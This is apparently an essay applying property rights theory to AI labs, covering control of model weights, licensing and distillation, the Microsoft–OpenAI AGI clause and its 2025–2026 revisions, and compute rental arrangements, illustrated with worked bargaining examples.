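His basic model has a firm that needs one asset, one manager and one skilled worker, both irreplaceable. Suppose the firm's output is worth 12 and neither person could earn anything elsewhere. If the manager owns the asset, he and the worker split the output and get 6 each. If he sells the asset to an outsider, three people have to agree, so each gets 4. The outsider will pay up to 4 for the asset, and the manager will accept anything above 2 because he still earns 4 as an employee, so they can agree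 on a price. Their joint gain of 2 comes from the worker, whose share falls from 6 to 4.

The outsider bids more than the manager because he contributes nothing to production and so gets nothing from the firm unless he owns it, while the manager gets something either way. Yet outsiders do not found firms in this model. A founder can expect both the sale price and a later salary, which together come to two thirds of the output in the example, while an outsider who founded the firm would get only a third.

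This version leaves out the later investments on which Hart and Moore's conclusion depends, but Gans then adds one, in which the worker can raise output by 3 at a personal cost of 1.2. Under the manager's ownership, the worker would get half of the increase, 1.5, and make the effort. Under an outsider's ownership, the worker would get only 1 and would not make it. The manager still sells, because keeping the firm would bring him 7.5 and selling can bring him 8, so an improvement worth more than it costs is lost. If the effort would instead add 6 and cost 2.4, the manager would get 9 by keeping the firm, so he keeps it.

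Hart and Moore describe which owner would maximize the total gain, while Gans describes who ends up as owner when people can trade. Outside investors can therefore own an AI lab even if its researchers are indispensable, and their ownership does not show that they are the best owners. But the founders in Gans's model care only about money. Hart notes that managers may also value pursuing a vision for their company, which they cannot transfer to a buyer. Founders who want to decide how a powerful AI system is used may refuse to sell control at a price that someone who cared only about money would accept.

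### The theory as a guide to AI labs

There are too few frontier labs for statistical studies like those of alliances and trucking. Evidence from other industries best supports the prediction that a company with poor alternatives gives up control when it bargains. Applying this prediction to a lab would mean looking at how much cash the lab had when it signed an agreement and where else it could have found chips.

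The theory deserves less trust as a guide to who should own the weights. Its answer depends on whose investment matters more, and nobody has measured that for a lab and its partner. We can't infer the answer from existing arrangements either, because they may only reflect who needed money when the deal was made.

The theory's weakest assumption seems to be that the parties can always renegotiate smoothly. Hart and Moore moved away from it in 2008, with a model in which people who feel shortchanged cooperate grudgingly. ALZA's researchers had behaved in much the same way. Although Ciba-Geigy held four fifths of ALZA's votes, the researchers went around its middle managers or ignored their instructions. In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy, frustrated, agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back.

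Written rights can also overstate a party's control. Leases between owner-drivers and trucking companies appear to restrict how the drivers may use their trucks, but Baker and Hubbard learned that the companies let drivers leave with their trucks even when the drivers broke a lease early. Baker and Hubbard call the restrictions a legal fiction that survives for regulatory reasons. Someone who read only the leases would have misjudged who controlled the trucks, and could make the same mistake by reading only an AI lab's contracts.

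## Who controls model weights when a partner also has a copy?

In the theory, ownership rests on excluding others, which is hard to do with a file. A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, so two companies can run the same model at once without interfering with each other. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing weight theft, a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing to build, but a competitor could use a copy at negligible extra cost.

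A partner may have a copy of the weights because it is licensed to build products on the model, or because it runs the lab's models in its own data centres. Companies often serve models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. *CloakLM* contrasts these serving sites with the more tightly controlled clusters used for training. Whoever runs the serving sites may be able to access the weights without having any right to use them.

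A partner with its own copy of a model's weights can put them to a new use without asking the lab, leaving the lab to find out and object. If the lab had the only copy, the partner would have to ask first. For now, owners depend mostly on the law, but engineers are trying to build technical controls that restore the owner's power to refuse. OPAQUE, for example, has published a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which locks weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration, however, used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

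### What the law protects

The law protects different parts of an AI system in different ways. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists copyright for code that people wrote, patents for eligible systems and methods, and trade secrecy for weights, datasets and prompts.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says model weights can qualify, and the company does not have to register them. Trade secrecy also avoids the question of who created the weights. Mayer Brown's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* explains that ownership of a secret comes from possessing it lawfully, whereas copyright and patents belong first to an author or inventor.

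According to the same guide, trade secrecy protects only against a competitor who obtains the secret by "improper means". That covers a thief but usually not a partner who received the weights under an agreement. The partner can still break the law by using the secret in a way it had a duty to avoid. But that duty usually comes from the agreement, so a court would have to look to its terms, which may not cover the use in question.

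Copyright would help the lab more, since a copyright owner can object to copying even by someone who never signed a contract. But it is doubtful that copyright covers weights. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office reaffirmed that a work needs a human author, as Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look* (2026) recounts, and the training process sets the numbers in a model. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* finds a similar problem in EU law and a second that seems harder to overcome. The EU's top court has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original, and each weight is in effect an instruction that can be expressed only as that number.

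Who controls the weights may also depend on the country. *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (Chiruvolu, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that major jurisdictions differ on whether the law protects AI tools at all. The scope for patents on these tools has widened in the UK and the EU, which may be leading some companies to rely less on secrecy. But a patent on a training method would not by itself settle who may use a particular set of weights, and an applicant has to disclose the method to get one.

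That leaves contracts, which The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls the last real line of defence. A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a partner passes the weights to someone else, the lab can sue the partner for breach but may have a much weaker claim against the recipient.

Outsiders may also have claims, because models can memorise parts of the books and articles in their training data. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) objects that no case supports this view, but says that if a model did contain a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, each new copy of the model would be a further infringement. A lab that gave its partner the weights could therefore expose the partner to a lawsuit, and no agreement between the two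 would bind the copyright holders.

### Uses that a licence leaves open

A licence grants specific rights and, in the theory, leaves every other decision to the owner. Property law applies that rule to a rented chip even if the rental agreement omits it. Copyright may not cover model weights, so the contract has to state the rule. It can do so in one sentence that reserves to the owner all rights the licence does not expressly grant. That sentence gives the lab the rights that, in the theory, come from buying the asset, and nobody has to list the possible uses. The lab still has to enforce the sentence against a company that already has the file.

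Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, raises the question of who owns the result. *Position: The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026) proposes a rule for projects between universities and companies. If the partners fine-tune a public model on a company's private data, the original weights stay open and the company owns the tuned version. The paper describes one such agreement, in which the university kept untrained models and models trained on public data. It describes the boundary between pre-training and post-training as an established norm in industry but not in contracts between institutions. The rule would not settle a dispute between a lab and its partner, because the original weights would already reflect the lab's private data and the tuned version would reflect both companies' data.

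A licensee could also use the model to train a successor, for example by having it write practice problems and grade the answers. The successor might contain none of the original model's weights, so a licence to use "the model" would not obviously cover it. The contract would need to settle whether the licensee may build such a successor and, if so, whether it can keep the successor after the licence ends.

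It is even harder for the lab to police the partner's use of the model for AI research. A licence for "internal use" may have been written with employees drafting emails in mind, but it could also cover thousands of copies of the model designing and running experiments. This could all happen inside the partner's data centre, so the lab might not know about it. If AI systems came to do most research, this could also be the most valuable use of the weights.

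Contracts are more likely to cover passing the weights to a third party, since the danger is obvious. But they may not anticipate every recipient, such as a subcontractor, a company that buys the partner or a government agency that asks for a copy. This kind of breach can also be impossible to undo. A lab can demand that a partner stop an experiment, but it can't make the weights secret again once they are public.

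Some developers deliberately give up the power to exclude others from using their weights. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW is a permissive licence written for AI models, because older software licences dealt mainly with source code. In an August 2026 review, OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 groups of models and releases under the licence, from 12 groups of publishers. OpenAI has also released open weights, under the name gpt-oss, and Microsoft's *OpenAI's open-source model gpt-oss on Azure AI Foundry and Windows AI Foundry* invites customers to fine-tune them and to train other models on their outputs. After such a release, the developer has little practical control over new uses, regardless of who formally owns the weights.

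### Microsoft's licensed weights

In November 2026 Microsoft announced MAI Licensed Weights. Companies can adapt the weights of Microsoft's own MAI models but may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026). The model runs in the customer's own part of Azure, and Microsoft does not publish the weights. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) gives the telecoms company AT&T as an example, with a cost 50 times lower.

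Customers thus have a specific right to change how the model behaves, while Microsoft still decides where it runs. A customer that wants to move its adapted model to a cheaper cloud, or to its own chips, has to ask Microsoft. Promoting its tuning service at its Build conference earlier in the year, Microsoft promised customers, "Only you control the resulting model." Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) contrasts this with renting a shared model that learns from everyone. But a customer that can use a model only on its supplier's computers does not have the residual control right over it, though the promise may well hold for who sees the model and who benefits from it.

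The Azure condition does not appear to be technically necessary either. Microsoft AI announced in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that developers would also be able to get MAI models through other hosts, including OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten.

The theory implies that the condition will affect what customers invest in. A customer that falls out with Microsoft cannot take the adapted weights elsewhere, but it can presumably take its own data and the tests it uses to judge the model, and use them to tune another company's model. It therefore has more reason to spend money on the data and tests than on work that only improves the MAI version.

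A cloud company can share model weights and still make money if customers need its computers to run them. In 2026 Microsoft joined Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and more than 20 other companies in signing an open letter in favour of open-weight models. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* treats the letter as a way to sell more Azure.

### If both sides hold a copy

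In the worked example of a lab and its compute partner, only one of them could have the weights, so strengthening one side's fallback weakened the other's. That trade-off disappears if both can have a copy. Suppose each may keep using its copy if the relationship ends, and could then earn half of what its own investment would have produced. The lab would earn 5i and the partner 4j. Agreement adds the remaining 5i + 4j, which they split equally.

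Lab: 5i + ½(5i + 4j) = 7.5i + 2j

Partner: 4j + ½(5i + 4j) = 2.5i + 6j

The lab invests 7.5 and the partner invests 6, the same amounts each would invest as sole owner. They produce 123 at a cost of 46.125, for a net gain of 76.875. That is more than either form of sole ownership yields, but less than the ideal of 82.

The calculation assumes that the lab's use of its copy does not reduce what the partner can earn from its own. If both sold the same model to the same customers, competition would push down their prices. Suppose that competition halves both fallbacks, to 2.5i and 2j.

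Lab: 2.5i + ½(7.5i + 6j) = 6.25i + 3j

Partner: 2j + ½(7.5i + 6j) = 3.75i + 5j

Now the lab invests 6.25 and the partner 5, and the net gain is about 70.5, slightly less than if the lab had the only copy.

| Who holds the weights | Lab invests | Partner invests | Lab's net gain | Partner's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab only | 7.5 | 4 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 70.9 |
| Partner only | 5 | 6 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 67.5 |
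| Both, without competition | 7.5 | 6 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 76.9 |
| Both, competition halves fallbacks | 6.25 | 5 | 34.5 | 35.9 | 70.5 |

If a lab that starts as sole owner gives its partner a copy and the two would not compete, the lab loses 4 and the partner gains 10. Any licence fee between those amounts leaves both better off. If competition would halve their fallbacks, the lab loses about 9.6 and the partner gains 9.2, so no fee would satisfy both. They break even if competition would destroy about 47 percent of each fallback. Sharing therefore removes the trade-off between the two sides' incentives only if they would stay largely out of each other's markets, for example because the lab sells a chatbot to consumers and the partner uses the model to run factories.

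The terms of the licence matter as much as possession of the file. If the partner has to delete its copy when the relationship ends, the copy adds nothing to its fallback, and the incentives are the same as under lab ownership. The model is also based on the assumption that a successful deal ends the competition. Competition law may stop two rivals from dividing up customers or fixing prices, and some of the loss would then remain even if they cooperated.

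Sharing also helps less if both sides' investments are built into the weights themselves, the case Schmitz studied. If each copy let its holder earn half of what both investments would have produced, the two fallbacks would be equal however much either side invested, so neither could improve its bargaining position by investing more. The lab would invest 5, the partner would invest 4 and the total would be 61.5, the same as when each can veto the other's use of the weights.

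### Learning from a model's outputs

A company can get much of a model's value without having its weights. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Microsoft used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 to train its Phi models, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

Keeping weights secret does not prevent distillation, because the lab sells the outputs. US trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper means, so it is uncertain how much the law would help against a customer that trained a model on outputs it had paid for. The lab can forbid distillation in its terms of use, but to enforce the ban it would have to distinguish customers who are collecting training data from those who have a lot of questions.

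Distillation weakens the lab's incentives even if the lab is the only owner. Suppose that the lab has the only copy, but the partner could distil a model that would earn it a quarter of what the lab's research produces, or 2.5i, if they parted. The lab's share is now

½(10i + 8j) + ½(5i) − ½(2.5i) = 6.25i + 4j

If the partner has the right to distil the model, the lab invests 6.25 instead of 7.5, because part of each improvement strengthens the partner's bargaining position. The partner still invests 4, and the total gain falls from 70.875 to about 67. The partner's gain rises from 26.75 to about 31.4, so it has good reason to bargain for this right when the two negotiate their contract.

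### Influence without control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Microsoft's rights over OpenAI amounted to control. British merger law recognises three levels of control. Full legal control comes from a controlling interest. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without a controlling interest, and material influence is the ability to affect that policy, for example by vetoing proposals. There is no sharp line between de facto control and material influence, so the regulator must examine both the terms of a relationship and how it works in practice.

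The CMA's decision *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (5 March 2025) concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI from 2019, and a high degree of it by the time of the decision, but not de facto control. Because the level of control had not changed, the CMA had no jurisdiction to review the partnership as a merger.

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and each company could sell products based on it, within limits. The CMA treated those rights as one source of Microsoft's influence, alongside its investment and supply of compute. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its own product on OpenAI's standard service instead. OpenAI also acted against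 Microsoft's interests at times, by finding new investors and by launching ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at its business customers.

Influence differs from control much as a veto differs from the right to decide. A company that can block a deal cannot necessarily order one. But the regulator examined who determined OpenAI's commercial policy, whereas property rights theory concerns who makes decisions about each asset. Microsoft could have lacked control over OpenAI's policy and still been free to choose some new uses for OpenAI's technology in its own products. The regulator's decision therefore does not establish who held the residual control rights over the weights, and the two companies have since changed their agreement.

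The CMA noted that Microsoft and OpenAI both developed and distributed AI models and sold services such as chatbots, which bears on whether they would compete. It also stressed that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The overlap has grown since then. By July 2026 Microsoft had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some product features, although the two labs' models still handled most of the traffic in its Copilot assistant, according to The Next Web (2026). The version of the shared-copy example with competition therefore describes Microsoft and OpenAI better than the version without it, but nobody has published an estimate of how much that competition would reduce each company's fallback.

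## What happened to the OpenAI and Microsoft clause that tied rights to AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle in advance who would control AGI. Their 2019 agreement excluded it from what Microsoft could license, although nobody knew when AGI would arrive or what it would look like. The companies later fought over the clause and rewrote it in October 2025. Their latest published terms, from April 2026, rely on calendar dates and do not mention AGI.

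### A licence that stopped short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed money for computing power but that building a product would change its focus, so it planned to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) quoted Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, as saying the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". In the theory's terms, OpenAI kept the residual control rights over whatever it invented, and Microsoft would get specific rights to the parts OpenAI chose to license.

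OpenAI warned investors in a 2018 term sheet that it might be hard to predict how important money would be once AGI existed. The term sheet became public in a 2026 trial over whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes it.

The 36-page contract from 2019, which was another exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI's public announcement in 2019 had instead described a system that could reach the level of a world expert in more fields than any one person. A system could meet the announcement's description and still be worse than people at most paid work, much of which is physical.

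OpenAI's nonprofit board had the job of deciding when the company had reached AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes an older version of OpenAI's website, which stated that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI.

Accounts of the clause differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. According to OpenAI's website, the exclusion applied to the AGI system itself, so Microsoft could presumably have kept using older models. The Decoder instead described a right to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. The difference mattered because Microsoft was building products on that technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Elon Musk in October 2020, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products".

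### Contracts that move control when something happens

Investors often agree in advance that a particular event will shift control of a company. Hart credits the main theory of such agreements to a 1992 paper by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton. In their model, a founder with no money of her own needs an investor. She gets private benefits from running the company, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision, that she cannot transfer. An investor with control might destroy those benefits for a little more profit, while a founder who kept control might continue running the company for her own satisfaction even when its assets would be worth far more elsewhere.

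A numerical example shows why control should depend on events. Suppose the company needs 90 from the investor, who will receive all the profit, and good and bad times are equally likely. Running the company is worth 30 to the founder in either case.

| | Profit if the company continues | Founder's private benefit | Profit from selling the company | Better decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 100 | 30 | 110 | Continue |
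| Bad times | 40 | 30 | 90 | Sell |

If the investor always has control, he sells the company in both good and bad times. In good times he would agree to continue for a payment of only 10, but the founder has no cash to pay him. If the founder always has control, she continues in good times, and in bad times she demands a payment before agreeing to sell. If the two split the gain from selling equally, the investor receives 50 in bad times. He then receives 75 on average, so he doesn't invest the 90.

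Now suppose the founder has control in good times and the investor has it in bad times. The investor gets 100 or 90, an average of 95, and is willing to invest. The company makes the better decision in both cases, so the founder and investor's combined gain averages 110, compared with 100 if the investor always has control.

In Kaplan and Strömberg's 2003 study of start-ups in information technology, software and telecommunications, many of the venture capital deals shift control in this way. If the company does very well, the investor gives up most of their control rights. Hart points out that control shifts because of how the company is doing, whether or not the founder has missed a payment.

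The AGI clause resembles the terms such a contract sets for the best outcomes, since Microsoft would lose rights if OpenAI succeeded beyond ordinary expectations. OpenAI's mission corresponds to the founder's vision. In 2019, Brockman described the licensing as a way to pay for building AGI "so we can fulfill our mission".

But the investor in the example still collects the profit after losing control. The AGI clause threatened Microsoft's income as well as its influence, because Microsoft earned money from products built on the licensed technology. Microsoft therefore had a much stronger reason to resist the trigger than an investor losing only board seats.

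### Could anyone verify that AGI had arrived?

An accountant can check whether a company's net worth has fallen below a set figure. Someone applying the charter's definition of AGI would have to decide whether "most" economically valuable work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. They would also have to decide whether a system that needs occasional supervision is "highly autonomous", and whether one that does slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price "outperforms" a person.

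Letting OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been reached avoided the need for a measurement, but it also let one party judge when the other's rights ended. A start-up contract would be similar if it let the founder declare that earnings were high enough for the investor to leave the board. Because OpenAI decided what counted as AGI, it controlled the limit of what looked like a specific right. A court might have overturned a declaration made in bad faith, but it would have had only the charter's wording to go by.

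In 2023 the companies reportedly adopted a financial test for AGI. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

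A profit target looks much more like the triggers that Kaplan and Strömberg found. But the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them. Profit is also a poor measure of what an AI system can do. During a takeoff, a lab might spend all its revenue on chips and report a loss even though its systems outperformed people at most work. A lab with weaker systems could become very profitable if it had little competition.

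The test makes more sense as protection for Microsoft, which would not lose its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay its investors in full. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its early investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The $100 billion in the profit test is a similar amount, but several investors were to share it. Neither company has explained how the profit test fitted with the definition in the 2019 contract.

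### Bargaining over the clause

A contract trigger that nobody can verify may be valuable to one side even if it is never used. Suppose Microsoft's licence is worth 40 to Microsoft, and ending it would be worth 20 to OpenAI. If a declaration of AGI has a one in four chance of surviving in court, it would cost Microsoft 10 on average and be worth 5 to OpenAI. Both would then be better off if Microsoft paid OpenAI between 5 and 10 to drop the clause. If better models raise the chance to one in two, the range rises to between 10 and 20. OpenAI's bargaining position would therefore improve as its models did, even if everyone agreed that AGI was still some way off.

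Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's power to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure the for-profit arm in preparation for a possible stock market listing. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed.

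Each company could therefore hold up the other. Microsoft's veto over the restructuring and OpenAI's AGI clause concerned separate matters, but the companies negotiated them together. In September 2025 they signed what Microsoft (2025) called a non-binding memorandum of understanding, and the binding agreement followed on 28 October.

### October 2025: a panel and two dates

Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include "models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails" (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft thus gained a specific right to the technology that the 2019 agreement had kept from it. OpenAI got Microsoft's support for the restructuring, which left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company, worth roughly $135 billion.

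The restructuring also changed what Microsoft had at stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock, which grows in value with the company. The reported profit test had relied on a cap on early investors' returns, so it is unclear how it could have continued in the same form. As a shareholder, Microsoft would now benefit from AGI even after its licence ended, like the investor in the example who gives up control but keeps the profit.

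AGI still mattered for several other rights. Once the panel verified it, OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would also end, and its Azure cloud would lose its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others, which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within compute limits. The companies did not publish the limits, but OpenAI said they were well above the compute used to train leading models at the time.

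The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but under the published terms it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and Microsoft could not start the process itself. OpenAI would usually have had good reason to declare early, because declaring would save it money and free it to license its technology to others. It might have preferred to wait if it was more worried about Microsoft building a rival system, because a declaration would lift the compute limits.

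An independent panel also needs criteria for judging whether a system is AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. It also reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but planned to "define what that means" when the time came.

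Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were set to end earlier than its rights to models. Microsoft could use OpenAI's "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first. Model weights generally didn't count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them lasted through 2032. But OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research property, so the earlier end date applied to those models.

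That exception could decide who has access to the most important model in a takeoff. A lab might keep its strongest model to itself and use it to design the next one. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to such a model would have lasted as long as its research rights, which would have ended when the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had released the model as a product, Microsoft could have used it through 2032. OpenAI presumably decided what to release, so it could have affected how long Microsoft's rights lasted without breaking the agreement.

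### April 2026: dates without AGI

The clause was still in force in February 2026. When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that their own agreement had not changed. "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", OpenAI (2026) wrote, though neither company published the definition.

Exactly two months later, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now "non-exclusive". OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI still owes Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, but there is now a limit on the total. The companies describe these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

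Commentators took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. Willison wrote that it was, "as far as I can tell", and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion. Neither company said this explicitly in the announcement. The inference is well supported for the revenue share, which no longer depends on technical progress, and for exclusivity, which has already ended. It is weaker for research methods and the compute limits on Microsoft, because the companies announced nothing about either.

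OpenAI's website no longer contains the statement that Microsoft's licences exclude AGI. This does little to show when the clause ended, because Microsoft had already obtained rights to post-AGI models in October 2025.

| | 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models | Pre-AGI technology that OpenAI chose to license | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032 |
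| Exclusivity | Microsoft is the preferred commercial partner | Until AGI | None |
| Research methods | Not announced | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not announced |
| Revenue share paid by OpenAI | Not announced | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not announced |
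| Limits on Microsoft's own AGI work | Not announced | Compute limits if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI | Not announced |

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in late July that the companies had revised their partnership "again". All the contract terms in the article match the April terms, so it does not appear to describe a further amendment.

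### Who gained from the revisions?

The changes before 2026 mostly favoured Microsoft on AGI. In 2019 OpenAI had the right to decide when AGI had arrived and what to do with it. The reported profit test limited OpenAI's right to decide when AGI had arrived, and the panel limited it further. The licence to post-AGI models then turned part of OpenAI's right to decide what to do with AGI into a specific right for Microsoft. In exchange, OpenAI got its restructuring and more freedom in other areas, such as developing products with third parties and releasing some open-weight models.

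The April amendment is more balanced. It ended exclusivity, so OpenAI can again license its technology to whomever it likes, as an owner normally can. The cap limits OpenAI's payments, but OpenAI can no longer escape them by declaring AGI. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that both companies wanted clearer financial terms and more flexibility to make deals with others.

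Microsoft's executives emphasised the value of the licence. Two days after the amendment, chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that intellectual property from partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time", according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* reports that chief executive Satya Nadella described OpenAI's technology as a royalty-free frontier model, available until 2032, and said "we fully plan to exploit it".

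Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in *Foreign Policy Journal*. TecStudio's *Microsoft revela receita de US$ 10 bilhões com OpenAI em um trimestre* (2026) puts the revenue for a single quarter at $10 billion, almost 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. The annual figure includes the revenue share, but Prior does not list that share separately, so the figure does not show how much OpenAI could have saved by declaring AGI.

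A date is much easier to verify than AGI, but it stays fixed whatever happens. If a takeoff began in 2028, Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models for more than four years, however powerful those models became. If it began in 2033, Microsoft would have no licence unless the companies had agreed on a new one. Aghion and Bolton argue that control should shift because the best person to decide depends on what has happened. The 2019 clause was an attempt to apply that principle, but nobody could measure its trigger. The 2026 licence instead ends on a date that may have little to do with when control needs to shift.

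### What the public terms leave open

The announcements are short summaries, and the contracts may settle matters they omit. The biggest omission in April was what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods. The companies may have kept the October terms, under which those rights last through 2030 unless the panel verifies AGI first. In that case, the panel still exists and AGI still has a contractual definition. The companies may instead have ended those rights or removed the AGI condition. Nadella's remark that Microsoft has "all the IP rights" does not resolve this, because he did not list them.

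The status of models that OpenAI uses only internally depends on the same question, as do the compute limits, which could become more restrictive as developers use more compute to train leading models. The effect of the "appropriate safety guardrails" for post-AGI models depends on who decides what is appropriate. If OpenAI decides, it could restrict Microsoft's use of a powerful model on safety grounds during the licence term. If Microsoft decides, the condition may impose few limits in practice.

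The companies have not explained what happens after 2032. Microsoft may have to delete its copies of the weights, or it may be able to keep using models it received before the deadline. It will probably also have versions it has adapted, and perhaps other models trained on OpenAI's outputs. If the contract leaves any of this out, OpenAI's ownership will help it most with whatever still requires its permission, and Microsoft will have the advantage with anything already running in its data centres, because it has possession.

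Microsoft can make itself less dependent on a new licence by building its own models before the current one ends in 2032. It was already doing so by June 2026, when *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) linked the effort to Microsoft's new freedom to compete with OpenAI. The better those models are in 2032, the less Microsoft will need to offer for a new licence.

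## Who can withdraw or redirect an AI lab's compute?

Model weights are useless without chips to run them on, and most AI labs rent much of their compute. The owner of rented chips keeps the residual rights over them and gets the chips back when the rental ends, so a lab's control over its compute depends on how easily the owner can end the rental. Most of Anthropic's large contracts are hard to end early, but in one of the biggest it rents from a rival that will soon be able to end the deal on three months' notice.

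### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent chips in Colossus and Colossus II, two data centres owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In February SpaceX had bought Musk's AI lab, xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). The same passage stated that SpaceX was also training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

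Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal. According to a comparison of their filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic had agreed by October to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic can therefore count on the chips only until the spring of 2027, although the terms extend into 2029.

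Anthropic would find this capacity hard to replace. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $3.3 billion a month across all suppliers, only slightly more than SpaceX alone will charge at full delivery.

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term, and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models. They were arguing that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to file the contracts.

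The right to cancel is a specific right because the contracts spell it out. Once SpaceX cancels, it regains the residual right to decide how the chips are used.

### What the right to cancel is worth

Suppose a set of chips earns a lab 9 a month before rent, and the rent is 3. If neither side can cancel, the lab keeps 6 and the chips' owner gets 3.

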